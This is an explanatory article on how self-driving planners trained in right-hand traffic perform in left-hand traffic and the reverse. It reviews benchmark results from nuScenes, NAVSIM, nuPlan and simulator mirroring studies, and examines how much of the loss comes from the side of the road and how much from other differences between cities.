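# Self-driving models across left-hand and right-hand traffic: distribution shift and the effect of foreign fleet data on a shared model

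## What changes when traffic keeps to the other side of the road?

A self-driving model, usually a neural network, turns readings from a car's cameras and other sensors into a path for the car. Many such models learn from recordings of human drivers, so they also learn the traffic rules of the places where those people drove. The most basic of these rules is which side of the road to drive on, and driving behavior learned on one side can be dangerous on the other. In right-hand traffic, as in France and the United States, vehicles keep to the right, while in left-hand traffic, as in Britain, Japan and Singapore, they keep to the left.

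Suppose the owner of a car from a French fleet drives it around Kent, England, for a week, correctly keeping to the left, while the car records. The manufacturer adds the recordings to the training data of a model that has so far seen only right-hand traffic, then sends the updated model to every car in the fleet. The old model may drive badly in Kent, and researchers have measured failures of this kind. The Kent recordings may also make the new model drive worse in Lyon, but this still needs to be tested, as no documented case of it happening to a production fleet's model has been found.

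Human drivers also have trouble when traffic changes sides. *Nearly half of drivers struggle with driving abroad* (2022), from the British motoring organisation the AA, reports a survey of 14,288 drivers in which 45% of UK drivers had experienced a problem in a country with right-hand traffic. Some 9% had forgotten where they were and carried on driving on the left, 5% had drifted to the left, and 3% had had a near-miss. These figures rely on drivers' recollections and don't include a count of journeys, so they don't give a failure rate per trip. Nearly all of these drivers presumably knew the local rule but followed habit anyway. A model trained only in France is worse placed, because it has learned to keep right without any information that another rule exists.

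### What reverses and what stays the same

Roughly 165 countries and territories keep right and 75 keep left. The ones that keep left hold about a third of the world's population and a quarter of its roads. Totals vary a little with what one counts as a territory (ScienceAlert gives 163 and 76). Between the two rules, a handful of things reverse exactly:

| | Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic |
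|---|---|---|
| Position on a two-way road | Right half | Left half |
| Usual side for overtaking | Left | Right |
| Direction round a roundabout | Anticlockwise | Clockwise |
| Turn that crosses oncoming traffic | Left turn | Right turn |
| Tight turn along the near kerb | Right turn | Left turn |

Many features of a road do not reverse when traffic keeps to the other side. If they did, a British road would be a mirror image of a French one, and the problem would be fairly easy. Text still runs from left to right, and sign designs, lane widths and road markings follow national standards unrelated to the side of the road. Local rules and customs also vary independently of it, and *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. San Francisco allows a right turn at a red light and New York City bans it, though both keep right. The mirror image of the San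 Francisco rule would be a left turn on red in London, but London prohibits all turns on red. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light changes to green, a custom known as the "Pittsburgh left". A model from elsewhere that accelerates on green would often have to brake hard there.

A traffic regime is the set of rules and habits that hold on certain roads at a certain time, including which side traffic keeps to. Boston and Pittsburgh, for example, have different regimes even though traffic keeps to the right in both cities.

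The side of the car the steering wheel is on doesn't always match the side of the road traffic uses in the usual way. "Left-hand drive" means the wheel is on the left, which is the usual arrangement where traffic keeps right, so the term is easy to confuse with left-hand traffic. In the Bahamas traffic keeps left, but most cars come from the United States and have the wheel on the left. In Myanmar traffic keeps right, but most cars are second-hand Japanese imports with the wheel on the right. The French car in Kent also has its wheel on the left but must keep left. The wheel's position should hardly matter to a model that steers from camera images, as long as the cameras are in the same places.

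### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Write *x* for the input, say a camera image together with the car's speed, and *y* for the correct action, say the path a competent local driver would take. The training data then follow a joint distribution with two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes the correct action given the input. Either can change from one country to another, and the consequences depend heavily on which one does.

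When only P(x) changes, the scenes are unfamiliar to the model, but the old answers still apply. Kent's hedges, house fronts and vans differ from those around Lyon, but a driver should stop for a pedestrian in both places. The model may do badly because it was trained on too few scenes like these. More examples should help, and they do not contradict the old ones.

When P(y | x) changes, the same input requires a different action. Suppose a car is on a two-way country lane with no markings, signs or other vehicles in view, and *y* is its distance from the middle of the road, positive to the right. Recordings will cluster at around +1 metre in France and −1 metre in Britain (illustrative figures). The two images can be alike in every respect that matters, so better perception would not help, because *x* does not show which side traffic keeps to.

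Often, though, the input contains a clue to the country, such as an oncoming car, a number plate or text on a sign. The two inputs then differ, and one function can give the right answer to each. Engineers can also supply the region directly, as an extra input *g*. P(y | x, g) can stay fixed even where P(y | x) does not, because the model is now predicting what to do on this lane in a particular region, such as Britain. Zhu and colleagues' model receives a region index alongside the image, the speed and a navigation command. They argue that without such information, training across locations is an "ill-posed problem with ambiguous samples".

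The Channel crossing shifts both factors. Oncoming cars appear on the other side of the image, which changes P(x), but a model could also use their position to identify which side traffic keeps to. The two regimes truly conflict only where such evidence is missing, as on empty lanes, in car parks or at the exit of a quiet junction. How often these scenes occur has to be measured. A model trained only in France cannot use the evidence, because oncoming cars always passed on the left in its training data and it never had to connect their position with a choice of side.

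Each Kent recording shows correct driving, so the recordings are not noise. The behavior of a model trained on both sets depends on the proportion of each and on whether its inputs show which set a recording belongs to.

### How a fleet's model learns, and how researchers test it

Models that learn from recordings are usually trained by behaviour cloning, which means learning to copy what human drivers did. Zhu and colleagues train a network to predict five points along the car's path over the next 2.5 seconds, and training reduces the distance between those points and where the human driver went. This procedure includes no explicit "keep right" rule. The model receives many examples of cars on the right, and whatever it learns of the rule is spread through its parameters, so an engineer cannot look it up and change it for driving on the left.

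Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness even in the country where its training data was recorded. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how small errors compound. Each error takes the car a little further from the situations in the recordings, so the model has less relevant data to draw on and makes more errors. Whether a test exposes this weakness depends on the test's design.

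In open-loop testing, the car follows the recorded drive whatever the model proposes, and the tester measures how far the proposed path is from the human driver's. In closed-loop testing, the model's own actions determine what it meets next. The two tests can rank the same planners in opposite orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, Karnchanachari and colleagues gave a learned planner called UrbanDriver 0.90 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop with replayed traffic. A simple rule-based planner, which follows the centre of the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, got 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in closed loop.

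An open-loop test puts the car back in the correct lane before every new prediction. If the model plans a path across the road, the test records only an error of some metres. It cannot show whether the model would have recovered or collided with an oncoming lorry. Testing that requires a simulator or a real road.

A few more terms describe what happens in a fleet:

- *Fleet data* are recordings from many vehicles in use, or model updates computed from such recordings.
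- The *shared model* is the single model that the operator trains on the whole fleet's data and sends back to the vehicles.
- *Aggregation* is the step that combines the vehicles' contributions.

Aggregation can take two forms. In central training, vehicles upload their recordings and the operator pools them on a server. In federated learning, each vehicle keeps its recordings, trains a copy of the model locally and sends only the resulting update, which the server averages with the others. Zhu and colleagues consider both for a case similar to that of the car in Kent, in which a fleet vehicle leaves the area its system supports and a human takes over and demonstrates how to drive there. An engineer can watch pooled recordings and see that the car was on the left, but in federated learning the server receives a long list of numbers, which need not include any record of where the car has been.

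### The datasets behind most of the evidence

Much of the evidence on how driving models transfer between left-hand and right-hand traffic comes from three public datasets, and their make-up limits what anyone can conclude.

For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore, about 5.5 hours in all. Boston supplies 55% of the annotated frames. The team chose these cities partly because traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore. They drove the same model of car with an identical sensor layout in both, so different cameras cannot explain a fall in performance between the cities. But they hand-picked interesting scenes, with many intersections and dense traffic, so the scenes are not a random sample of driving. Researchers generally test planners on nuScenes in open loop.

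nuPlan is much larger, with 1,282 hours from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, of which 128 hours come with camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Karnchanachari and colleagues had people drive the whole of it manually, so that a planner trained on it would not copy the quirks of an automated system. They left out night driving and heavy rain. Each city has its peculiarities, which *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that first announced the dataset, lists: casino pick-up points and very wide junctions in Las Vegas, double parking in Boston, the left-turn custom in Pittsburgh, and left-hand traffic in Singapore. The dataset comes with a closed-loop simulator, whose scoring marks a planner down for entering lanes that belong to oncoming traffic.

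The NAVSIM benchmark reuses nuPlan's recordings and, according to *BLUE* (2026), has about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples. The model sees the scene once and plans four seconds ahead. A simulated car then carries out the plan while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The original paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), presents this as a compromise between the ease of open-loop testing and the better measurements of closed-loop testing. The model never has to respond to the results of its own plan, so the authors who call the benchmark closed-loop go too far. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes the first version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics. The second version comes closer to a closed loop because it adds a stage in which the model plans again from synthetic views that depend on its first plan.

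NAVSIM's score combines collisions, staying on the drivable surface, time to collision, progress and comfort. None of these penalises a plan just for being in the oncoming lane, which also counts as drivable surface, so a wrong-side plan on an empty road may lose few points. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that the score correlates positively with closed-loop performance, although some planners rank differently on the two.

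Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, broke down two of the datasets by city, in hours:

| City | Traffic | nuScenes, training | NAVSIM, training | NAVSIM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Right-hand | 2.12 | 12.14 | 3.63 |
| Las Vegas | Right-hand | none | 72.68 | 4.02 |
| Pittsburgh | Right-hand | none | 9.68 | 1.68 |
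| Singapore | Left-hand | 1.68 | 5.82 | 1.09 |

Singapore makes up less than 6% of the NAVSIM training hours and has a twelfth as much data as Las Vegas. A model trained only on Singapore may drive poorly abroad just because it had less training data. Singapore is also the only place with left-hand traffic in any of the three datasets. Its vegetation, buildings, vehicles and road markings differ from those of the American cities, so a comparison between Boston and Singapore cannot separate the effect of traffic side from these other differences.

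## How much worse does a model drive on the side it was not trained for?

Published results range from almost no loss in performance to a tenfold rise in error, and most of them come from moving a planner between Boston and Singapore. The tenfold figure is from Naeinian and colleagues, who tested 19 versions of one planner in both directions. Tests of other planners between the same two cities found much smaller losses.

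### From Boston to Singapore and back

The planner, LAW, turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds. Naeinian and colleagues trained it on the nuScenes recordings from one city and tested it on those from the other with no further training there, a procedure called zero-shot transfer. The open-loop tests measured the average distance from the human driver's path (the path error) and how often the planned path would hit something (the collision rate). The researchers express the loss as a ratio:

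R = error in the other city ÷ error in the training city

A ratio of 1 means no loss. The 19 versions differ in their backbone, the part of the network that turns images into features for the planner to use. One of them, Swin Transformer, is a standard backbone that had already learned from labelled photographs. It gave these results:

| Trained in | Tested in | Path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
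| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |

The ratio for path error is 9.77 when a model trained in Boston is tested in Singapore, but only 1.28 when a model trained in Singapore is tested in Boston. Collisions rose about nineteenfold in the Singapore test and hardly at all in the Boston test.

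Planning to drive on the wrong side of the road probably does not explain all of the 5.86-metre error. A traffic lane is usually 3 to 4 metres wide, so a plan that is correct except for being one lane over misses by roughly that much. The error grows from 3.55 metres at one second to 8.14 metres at three seconds, which would fit a plan at the wrong speed better than a plan in the wrong lane. This is only a guess, because Naeinian and colleagues don't separate sideways from forward error.

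### The backbone that seemed to close the gap

Naeinian and colleagues also tried backbones with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by predicting the hidden parts of an image from the visible ones. I-JEPA, pretrained on nuScenes itself, gave the best result. After training in Boston, the model had an error of 0.79 metres there and 0.95 metres in Singapore, a ratio of 1.20, and its collision rate was lower in Singapore than in Boston. They conclude that pretraining on driving images substantially reduces the performance lost when a model moves between cities.

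The same backbone did badly when the planner's training data came from Singapore, with an error of 2.50 metres in Singapore and 3.50 metres in Boston. None of the 19 backbones had an error below 2 metres in all four combinations of training and test city.

The result also depends on the shape of the images. The ratio of 1.20 comes from wide images, which keep the camera's proportions. With square images, the same kind of network and the same pretraining gave 4.05 metres from Boston to Singapore (compared with 0.95 for wide images) and 0.64 metres from Singapore to Boston (compared with 3.50). It's unclear why changing the image shape would make transfer much worse in one direction and much better in the other. Naeinian and colleagues acknowledge that each figure comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs may explain much of this pattern.

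The test may also not have been zero-shot. The pretraining used nuScenes sequences from all six cameras, and the paper does not mention leaving out either city. If the sequences included Singapore, the backbone had already been trained on images of the city's streets, though not on the paths that people drove there. A manufacturer could do the same with unlabelled video from a new country, so the result would still be useful, but it wouldn't show how well a model drives in a place absent from all its training data.

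Even the within-city figures are uncertain. For the I-JEPA version with the ratio of 1.20, the main table lists within-city errors of 0.79 metres in Boston and 2.50 metres in Singapore, but a supplementary table lists 1.38 and 4.52. The main table is probably more reliable, because for several other backbones the supplementary table repeats the cross-city errors where the within-city errors should be.

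### Other planners lose less

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, divided nuScenes by city in the same way and tested two other planners, VAD-T and SparseDrive-S. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar test of SparseDrive in three districts of Singapore. Path errors after the move, in metres, were:

| Planner | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
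|---|---|---|
| LAW with Swin Transformer (Naeinian and colleagues) | 5.86 | 1.11 |
| VAD-T (Yasarla and colleagues) | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| SparseDrive-S (Yasarla and colleagues) | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| SparseDrive (*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*) | 1.06 to 1.32 | not reported |

The three groups may have calculated the error differently, but that could hardly explain such a wide gap. The 5.86-metre figure looks like an outlier and should not be used to judge how much worse models generally drive when they change sides.

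Yasarla and colleagues trained the planners further on recordings from the new city, and the improvement gives a rough idea of how much the missing local data had increased the planners' error. SparseDrive-S's error fell from 0.90 to 0.54 metres in Singapore and from 1.01 to 0.67 metres in Boston, so without local data it had been about 1.7 times as large in Singapore and 1.5 times as large in Boston. VAD-T's error fell by only about 0.05 metres in either city. This measure is indirect, because the paper doesn't give errors for a planner tested in its training city.

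In the three Singapore districts, SparseDrive's error was 1.7 to 2.2 times its home figure of 0.61 metres in Boston. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51%, a tenfold to fiftyfold increase, but the Boston rate is so close to zero that a few frames could greatly change the ratio. The differences between the districts are more informative. Holland Village had five times the collision rate of Queenstown, although traffic keeps left in both.

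Based on these tests, a planner moved between Boston and Singapore probably makes about one and a half to two times its usual path error. This estimate comes only from open-loop tests and includes the effects of all differences between the cities, not just the side of the road.

### Is one direction worse than the other?

Naeinian and colleagues write that transfer from Boston to Singapore is consistently worse than the reverse, across test settings and backbone families. If this held generally, it would matter to manufacturers, because models trained in right-hand traffic would transfer poorly to left-hand traffic, while models trained in left-hand traffic would transfer fairly well to right-hand traffic.

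By the ratio R, Boston to Singapore is the worse direction for 17 of the 19 backbones, but many of them drove so badly in Singapore, even after training there, that they had little room to get worse in Boston. With one version of DINOv2, another self-supervised backbone, the error was 3.69 metres in Singapore and 3.80 metres in Boston, which gives an excellent ratio of 1.03 even though the planner was far off in both cities. Measured in metres, Boston to Singapore is the worse direction for 12 of the 19.

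Backbones with no pretraining also gave mixed results. The largest had an error of 3.64 metres when trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, and 0.68 metres in the other direction, while two smaller ones had errors of 3.6 to 3.8 metres in both directions. In the tests by Yasarla and colleagues, results were nearly equal in the two directions. VAD-T did slightly worse in Singapore and SparseDrive-S slightly worse in Boston.

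NAVSIM adds two more American cities, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh, to the comparison. Naeinian and colleagues trained TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, on one city at a time and tested it on all four. With a standard supervised backbone it had these scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| Trained in | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
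| Boston | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

In Singapore, the planner trained there did no better than the three American planners, which had trained on right-hand traffic. This comparison could understate the harm from switching sides, because Singapore's 5.82 hours of training data may be too little to learn from and the NAVSIM score does not directly penalise driving on the wrong side. A planner trained on all four cities scored 59.9 in Singapore, so better driving was possible.

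In each American city, the planner trained on data from Singapore came last, about 10 points behind the next lowest. It averaged 48.9 over the three cities it was not trained on, against 56.8 for the planner trained on data from Boston. Naeinian and colleagues attribute this to both the small amount of data and the change of driving side. The table does not show how much each contributed, though the planner from Pittsburgh did clearly better with less than twice as much data.

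Here too, the worse direction depends on the measure. The Boston planner lost 32 points by moving to Singapore, while the Singapore planner gained 4.5 by moving to Boston because its score at home was so low. Judged only by the score after the move, Singapore to Boston is worse in 16 of the 19 versions of TransFuser. The results therefore don't support the claim that one direction is consistently worse. At most, they show that a planner with a good score at home has more points to lose.

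### A test across many countries

Two cities are too few to represent left-hand and right-hand traffic worldwide. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,847 hours of driving video from 63 countries and regions, collected from YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The videos were used to train and test vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. One experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, only on countries with right-hand traffic, such as China and the United States, and tested it on places with left-hand traffic, such as Japan and Britain.

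This test is closer than the others to the case of the French car in Kent. The model had to describe the scene, estimate where other road users were, and predict the car's path and manoeuvre, such as braking or turning left. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the planning score combines the path and the manoeuvre.

| Training and test data | Scene description and risk | Positions of road users | Planning | Manoeuvre alone |
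|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed countries in both | 89.15 | 74.46 | 51.24 | 29.52 |
| Right-hand traffic, then left-hand | 89.24 | 75.11 | 58.53 | 10.95 |
| China, then the United States | 87.34 | 74.56 | 59.69 | 11.69 |

The change of side accounts for at most a small part of the model's loss of accuracy on the manoeuvre. Accuracy fell by almost 19 points when traffic changed sides, but it also fell by almost 18 points between China and the United States, which both drive on the right. The rest of the fall must come from something else about leaving the training countries, or from how the tests were set up.

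Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the traffic direction affects planning more than it affects scene understanding. Their manoeuvre scores fit this, but the combined planning score was 7 points higher on left-hand traffic than in the mixed test. The two tests used different clips, so the left-hand clips may just have been easier to predict.

The manoeuvre measure is also weak. GPT-5, a general-purpose model not specially trained for driving, scored 22.39 on the mixed test, twice the score of the specially trained model on the side it was not trained for. The answers used for scoring come from software that estimates the car's movement from the video, and Wang and colleagues warn that some errors probably remain in difficult scenes. The test is also open-loop, meaning that the model's answers don't affect how the car moves.

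### Large losses with no change of side

A planner can lose more than half its score in a new city even when traffic keeps to a familiar side. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested planners trained on nuPlan in closed loop on 1,182 scenes from San Francisco and four German cities. Traffic keeps right in all five cities, as it does in most of nuPlan. The planners receive a map and the positions of other road users, so unfamiliar images did not cause the drop.

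PlanTF, which learns by copying human drivers, scored 84.27 out of 100 on the usual nuPlan test and 34.00 in the new cities. Diffusion Planner, which learns the same way, fell from 89.87 to 37.49, and scored 21.50 in Munich alone. PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, fell from 92.84 to 48.07. The recorded human driving still scored 90.71 in the new scenes, so the scoring was not the main cause of these drops.

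Canevaro and colleagues point to the dense crowds of pedestrians and cyclists, which are rare in nuPlan. Much of the loss came from planners making too little progress. PlanTF covered on average only 36% of the human driver's distance. The planners rarely drove against traffic. Each scored at least 97 out of 100 for keeping to the correct direction, although the researchers had loosened the limits for this measure to suit narrow European streets.

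These drops are as large as many of those between Boston and Singapore, so a lower score in Singapore is not by itself evidence that the side of the road caused the drop.

CaRL's score fell much less than the other planners' scores, from 93.87 on nuPlan to 72.57 in the new cities. CaRL learns by reinforcement learning: it tries out actions in simulation and receives rewards for progress, safety and comfort. This practice may help it recover from unfamiliar situations, but Canevaro and colleagues have not isolated the cause.

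A policy trained by self-play did well when traffic changed sides. The policy, described in *TerraZero* (2026), learned by driving in simulation among copies of itself, with no human recordings to imitate. After training only on American maps, it scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. According to the paper, the American-trained policy had learned to follow the lanes of the local map rather than to keep right. But in a simulated example from *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a policy trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and collided head-on.

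### What a test at home can predict

Because the loss varies so much between models, an operator would want to know in advance how its model will behave after a move. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a small number of Boston images to try to predict this for released driving models.

They took nuScenes images with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited copies of each. One copy leaves out the pedestrian, and the other is darkened to resemble night. A model that pays attention to pedestrians should change its plan when the pedestrian disappears, and it should plan much the same path in the dark. From the plans, Yang and colleagues calculated several measures:

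- *Exposure* is the length of the planned path divided by the length of the human driver's.
- *Hazard sensitivity* is how much safer the plan becomes when the model can see a pedestrian who is in the way, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also checked whether this gain grows with the danger.
- *Specificity* is how steady the plan stays when they remove a pedestrian who was not in the way.
- The *lighting ratio* is the change in the plan from removing the pedestrian, divided by the change from darkening the image.

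The researchers used 88 Boston images to write down seven predictions and the rules for judging them before calculating anything for Singapore. They then tested the predictions on 148 Singapore images. The test covers five models and excludes a sixth because its developer released a newer version after the predictions were fixed.

Four predictions held. Darkening the image changed every model's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. The models kept roughly the same order for exposure (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order) and for specificity (0.60, exactly the preset threshold). SimLingo, a model trained in a simulator, again collided most often, at about the same rate whether or not the pedestrian was visible.

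The exact values carried over to Singapore less well. Only 60% stayed within the range estimated in Boston, while Yang and colleagues had predicted more than 70%. They had also predicted that hazard sensitivity would stay below 0.15 for every model, but the Singapore data could not rule out higher values for two models. Their prediction about which models would change most between the cities was the opposite of what happened.

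Four of the five models had trained on datasets that include Singapore, so the test doesn't measure how much worse they drive on an unfamiliar side. The exception, SimLingo, trained in the CARLA simulator, whose maps have only right-hand traffic, according to *TerraZero*. Its plans came dangerously close to a pedestrian within 1.5 seconds in 61.3% of the Boston scenes and 56.1% of the Singapore scenes. SimLingo was therefore no worse on the unfamiliar side, but it did badly in both cities, partly because it had never trained on real images.

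Some of the agreement between the cities probably reflects a weakness the models have everywhere, since a model that fails to react to pedestrians in Boston can easily do the same in Singapore. In a further set of Singapore scenes, Yang and colleagues examined 787 cases where a model that could not see the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of them. When the model could see the pedestrian, it made a real attempt to avoid them in only 15 cases (1.9%). These were open-loop tests, so the figure is not a real accident rate.

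Existing rankings were of little help in choosing a model for Singapore. Path error on nuScenes and the NAVSIM score had rank correlations of at most 0.43 with how often the models kept clear of pedestrians there. Specificity measured in Boston had a correlation of 0.83, though with only six models this could be luck. Yang and colleagues also estimated how many images each check needs. For the lighting result, 14 images were enough for every model, and for four of the six models, 51 were enough to show that the planned distance differed from a human's. Testing whether a model responds to pedestrians at all can take hundreds of images in which it needs to react.

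## How much of the failure comes from the side of the road itself?

A planner's drop in performance between Boston and Singapore does not show how much the side of the road matters, because the cities also differ in other ways, though researchers sometimes treat it as if it did. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained the UrbanDriver planner only on Las Vegas and tested it in all four nuPlan cities. Its performance dropped by 53.8% in open loop, and by 35.1% and 41.5% in two closed-loop tests. It did worst in Singapore, and they suggest left-hand traffic as the reason. They may be right, but they did not test the effect of left-hand traffic separately from the other differences.

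*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, which introduces a training method called NOMAD, contains a more direct test. The researchers mirrored Singapore's roads in a simulator so that traffic kept right. A driving policy (the network that chooses the car's actions) trained in Boston then regained only about an eighth of the success it had lost by moving to Singapore. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from other differences between the cities, although the test's design probably makes the side of the road look less important than it is.

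### What else differs between the two cities

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) describes Boston's roads as grid-like and Singapore's intersections as curved, and the NOMAD paper adds that lanes are often narrower in Singapore. Traffic is also thinner there, at about 0.45 vehicles per kilometre of lane, compared with 0.81 in Boston and 0.85 in Pittsburgh, calculated from the densities that the NOMAD paper fitted to nuPlan's recordings. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenes come from a single district, one-north, so results for "Singapore" describe only that district.

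The amount of training data often differs too, as it did in the NAVSIM tests. The NOMAD researchers removed this difference by drawing 4,000 scenes at random from each city, 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. Equally large sets of scenes may still differ in diversity, since scenes from one district probably vary less than scenes from a whole city. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) studied models that predict where other vehicles will go, and found that a dataset's diversity, as well as its size, affects how well it prepares a model for new places.

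Singapore's scenes do not seem inherently harder than Boston's. The researchers converted human driving into the limited set of movements available to their policies and replayed it. The cars reached their goals 88.26% of the time in Singapore and 85.47% of the time in Boston.

An unfamiliar road layout can make a planner perform badly even when traffic keeps to the same side. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) took a planner with a component trained on Nagoya University's campus and tested it at three new sites in the same part of Japan, where traffic keeps left. They measured how far the planned path moved sideways from the direction of the starting lane over eight seconds. The average was 4.5 metres on a research campus and 4.8 metres in a suburb, but 31.9 metres in an open park, whose layout differs from the paired opposing lanes of the training sites. They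 then trained the planner further on rotated and bent versions of its familiar roads, without any data from the park. With a component from a different training site, the park average fell to 11.1 metres. The measure is crude, because a correct path round a bend also moves sideways, and the test had only 24 scenes. Still, the improvement suggests that road shape caused much of the problem.

### Reversing the side on the same roads

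For the mirroring test, NOMAD used behaviour cloning to train one policy on data from Boston and another on data from Singapore. Each policy receives the car's speed and goal, the positions of nearby vehicles, and up to 200 pieces of the map, such as lanes and road edges, but no camera images. A drive succeeds if the car comes within two metres of its goal in nine seconds.

Mirroring flips a whole scene, including the road, the vehicles and their goals. Singapore's traffic then keeps right, but its lanes are as narrow as before and its junctions are just as close together. If the side of the road were the main problem, the Boston policy should do almost as well in mirrored Singapore as it does in Boston. The success rates were:

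| Policy trained in | Roads | Traffic on the familiar side | Traffic on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 55.77% | not tested |
| Boston | Singapore | 43.96% (mirrored) | 42.25% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 55.49% | not tested |
| Singapore | Boston | 38.20% (mirrored) | 36.67% |

The Boston policy lost 13.52 percentage points when moved to Singapore, and mirroring recovered 1.71 of them. The Singapore policy lost 18.82 points when moved to Boston, and mirroring recovered 1.53, about a twelfth. The NOMAD paper concludes that the driving side cannot explain all of the loss, and points to road geometry, junction layout, lane widths and traffic density.

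The gains are small, and chance could explain part of them, although success rose in both directions. A gain of 1.71 points is about 14 of the 800 test scenes, and the paper gives no margin of error for this test.

Mirroring also lowered the realism score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely simulated driving matches human recordings in speed, acceleration, distance to other vehicles and similar features. The score fell from 0.6795 to 0.6756 for the Boston policy in Singapore, and from 0.6585 to 0.6278 for the Singapore policy in Boston. Putting traffic back on the familiar side should not make a policy drive less like a human, and the paper does not explain why it did. This is only a guess, but the mirrored maps may be flawed. After flipping a scene, the researchers had to reorient the road edges separately from the lanes, and a mistake there could lower both scores.

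The two untested combinations in the table matter more. Mirrored Singapore shows how much the side of the road affects the Boston policy on roads it already handles badly. A car that runs off a narrow lane fails whichever side traffic keeps to, so mirroring cannot rescue that drive. On Boston's own roads, where the policy copes better, reversing the side might cause a loss of far more than 1.71 points. The researchers could have checked this by testing the Boston policy in mirrored Boston, where only the side would be new to it. Mirroring recovers one eighth of the loss in Singapore, but the side of the road may cause a different share.

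The policies also performed poorly in their home cities. The Boston policy failed in 44% of drives in Boston and 58% in Singapore, so the change of city isn't needed to explain most of its failures in Singapore.

### How the failed drives end

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* sorts the failed drives by what went wrong. The figures are percentages of all drives:

| Outcome | Boston policy in Singapore | Singapore policy in Boston |
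|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Collided | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Left the road and collided | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ran out of time | 20.5 | 33.3 |
| All failures | 57.7 | 63.3 |

In Singapore, 36.0% of drives failed after the car left the road and only 3.9% after a collision (both figures include the 2.7% of drives with both). The researchers take this as a sign that road geometry is the main difficulty. In one example, two cars using the Boston policy drift off a narrow Singapore road within 2.4 seconds. But the researchers do not give the same breakdown for policies tested in their home cities, so it is unclear how often the Boston policy drives off the road in Boston.

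Collisions occurred in 11.2% of drives in Boston, almost three times the rate in Singapore. Boston also has about 1.8 times as many vehicles per kilometre of lane as Singapore, so a car that strays into the wrong lane there is more likely to hit something. The higher collision rate therefore need not mean that switching from left to right is more dangerous than the reverse.

Some crashes clearly come from keeping to the wrong side. In one Singapore scene, the Boston policy controls two cars approaching each other. Each drifts to its right, towards the opposing lane, and they collide head-on after 3.3 seconds. In the Boston crash from the previous section, the Singapore policy controls four cars. One moves left into the oncoming lane and hits another after 3.6 seconds, and a third drifts left until it leaves the road. By the end, three of the four cars have collided, two have left the road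 and none has reached its goal. Keeping to the wrong side can therefore also cause failures in the "left the road" category, so the breakdown is a poor guide to how much the side matters.

The researchers chose these scenes as illustrations and did not count how many failures were of this kind. Their other examples include a car that runs into the back of a slower one and a car that enters a junction without giving way. Neither has an obvious connection to which side of the road cars drive on.

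The test also makes driving on the wrong side safer than it would be in real traffic, because the same policy controls every moving vehicle. If all of them kept right in Singapore, they could pass one another without trouble once they had changed sides, while a single car keeping right among Singaporean drivers would soon meet oncoming traffic. The paper repeats its main tests with the other vehicles following recorded drives, but reports no mirroring result with this setup.

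Neither score directly measures whether a car is on the correct side of the road. A car can drive in the oncoming lane, return to its own and still succeed by reaching its goal. It can even succeed after a collision, because the simulator does not stop it. The realism score includes the distance to the nearest road edge, but on a two-lane road this is about the same in either lane.

The goals also make the task easier. Exact replays of the human drives always reach them, so the goals must lie where the human drivers went, normally on the correct side of the road. A policy that steers towards its goal therefore gets a hint about which side to use, which a car on a long road with a distant destination would not get.

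### A move with no change of side

NOMAD also tests a policy moved from Boston to Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps right. Further self-play training on a map of Pittsburgh improved the policy about as much as similar training did in moves that changed the side of the road. This suggests that the extra training mostly corrects problems unrelated to the side of the road.

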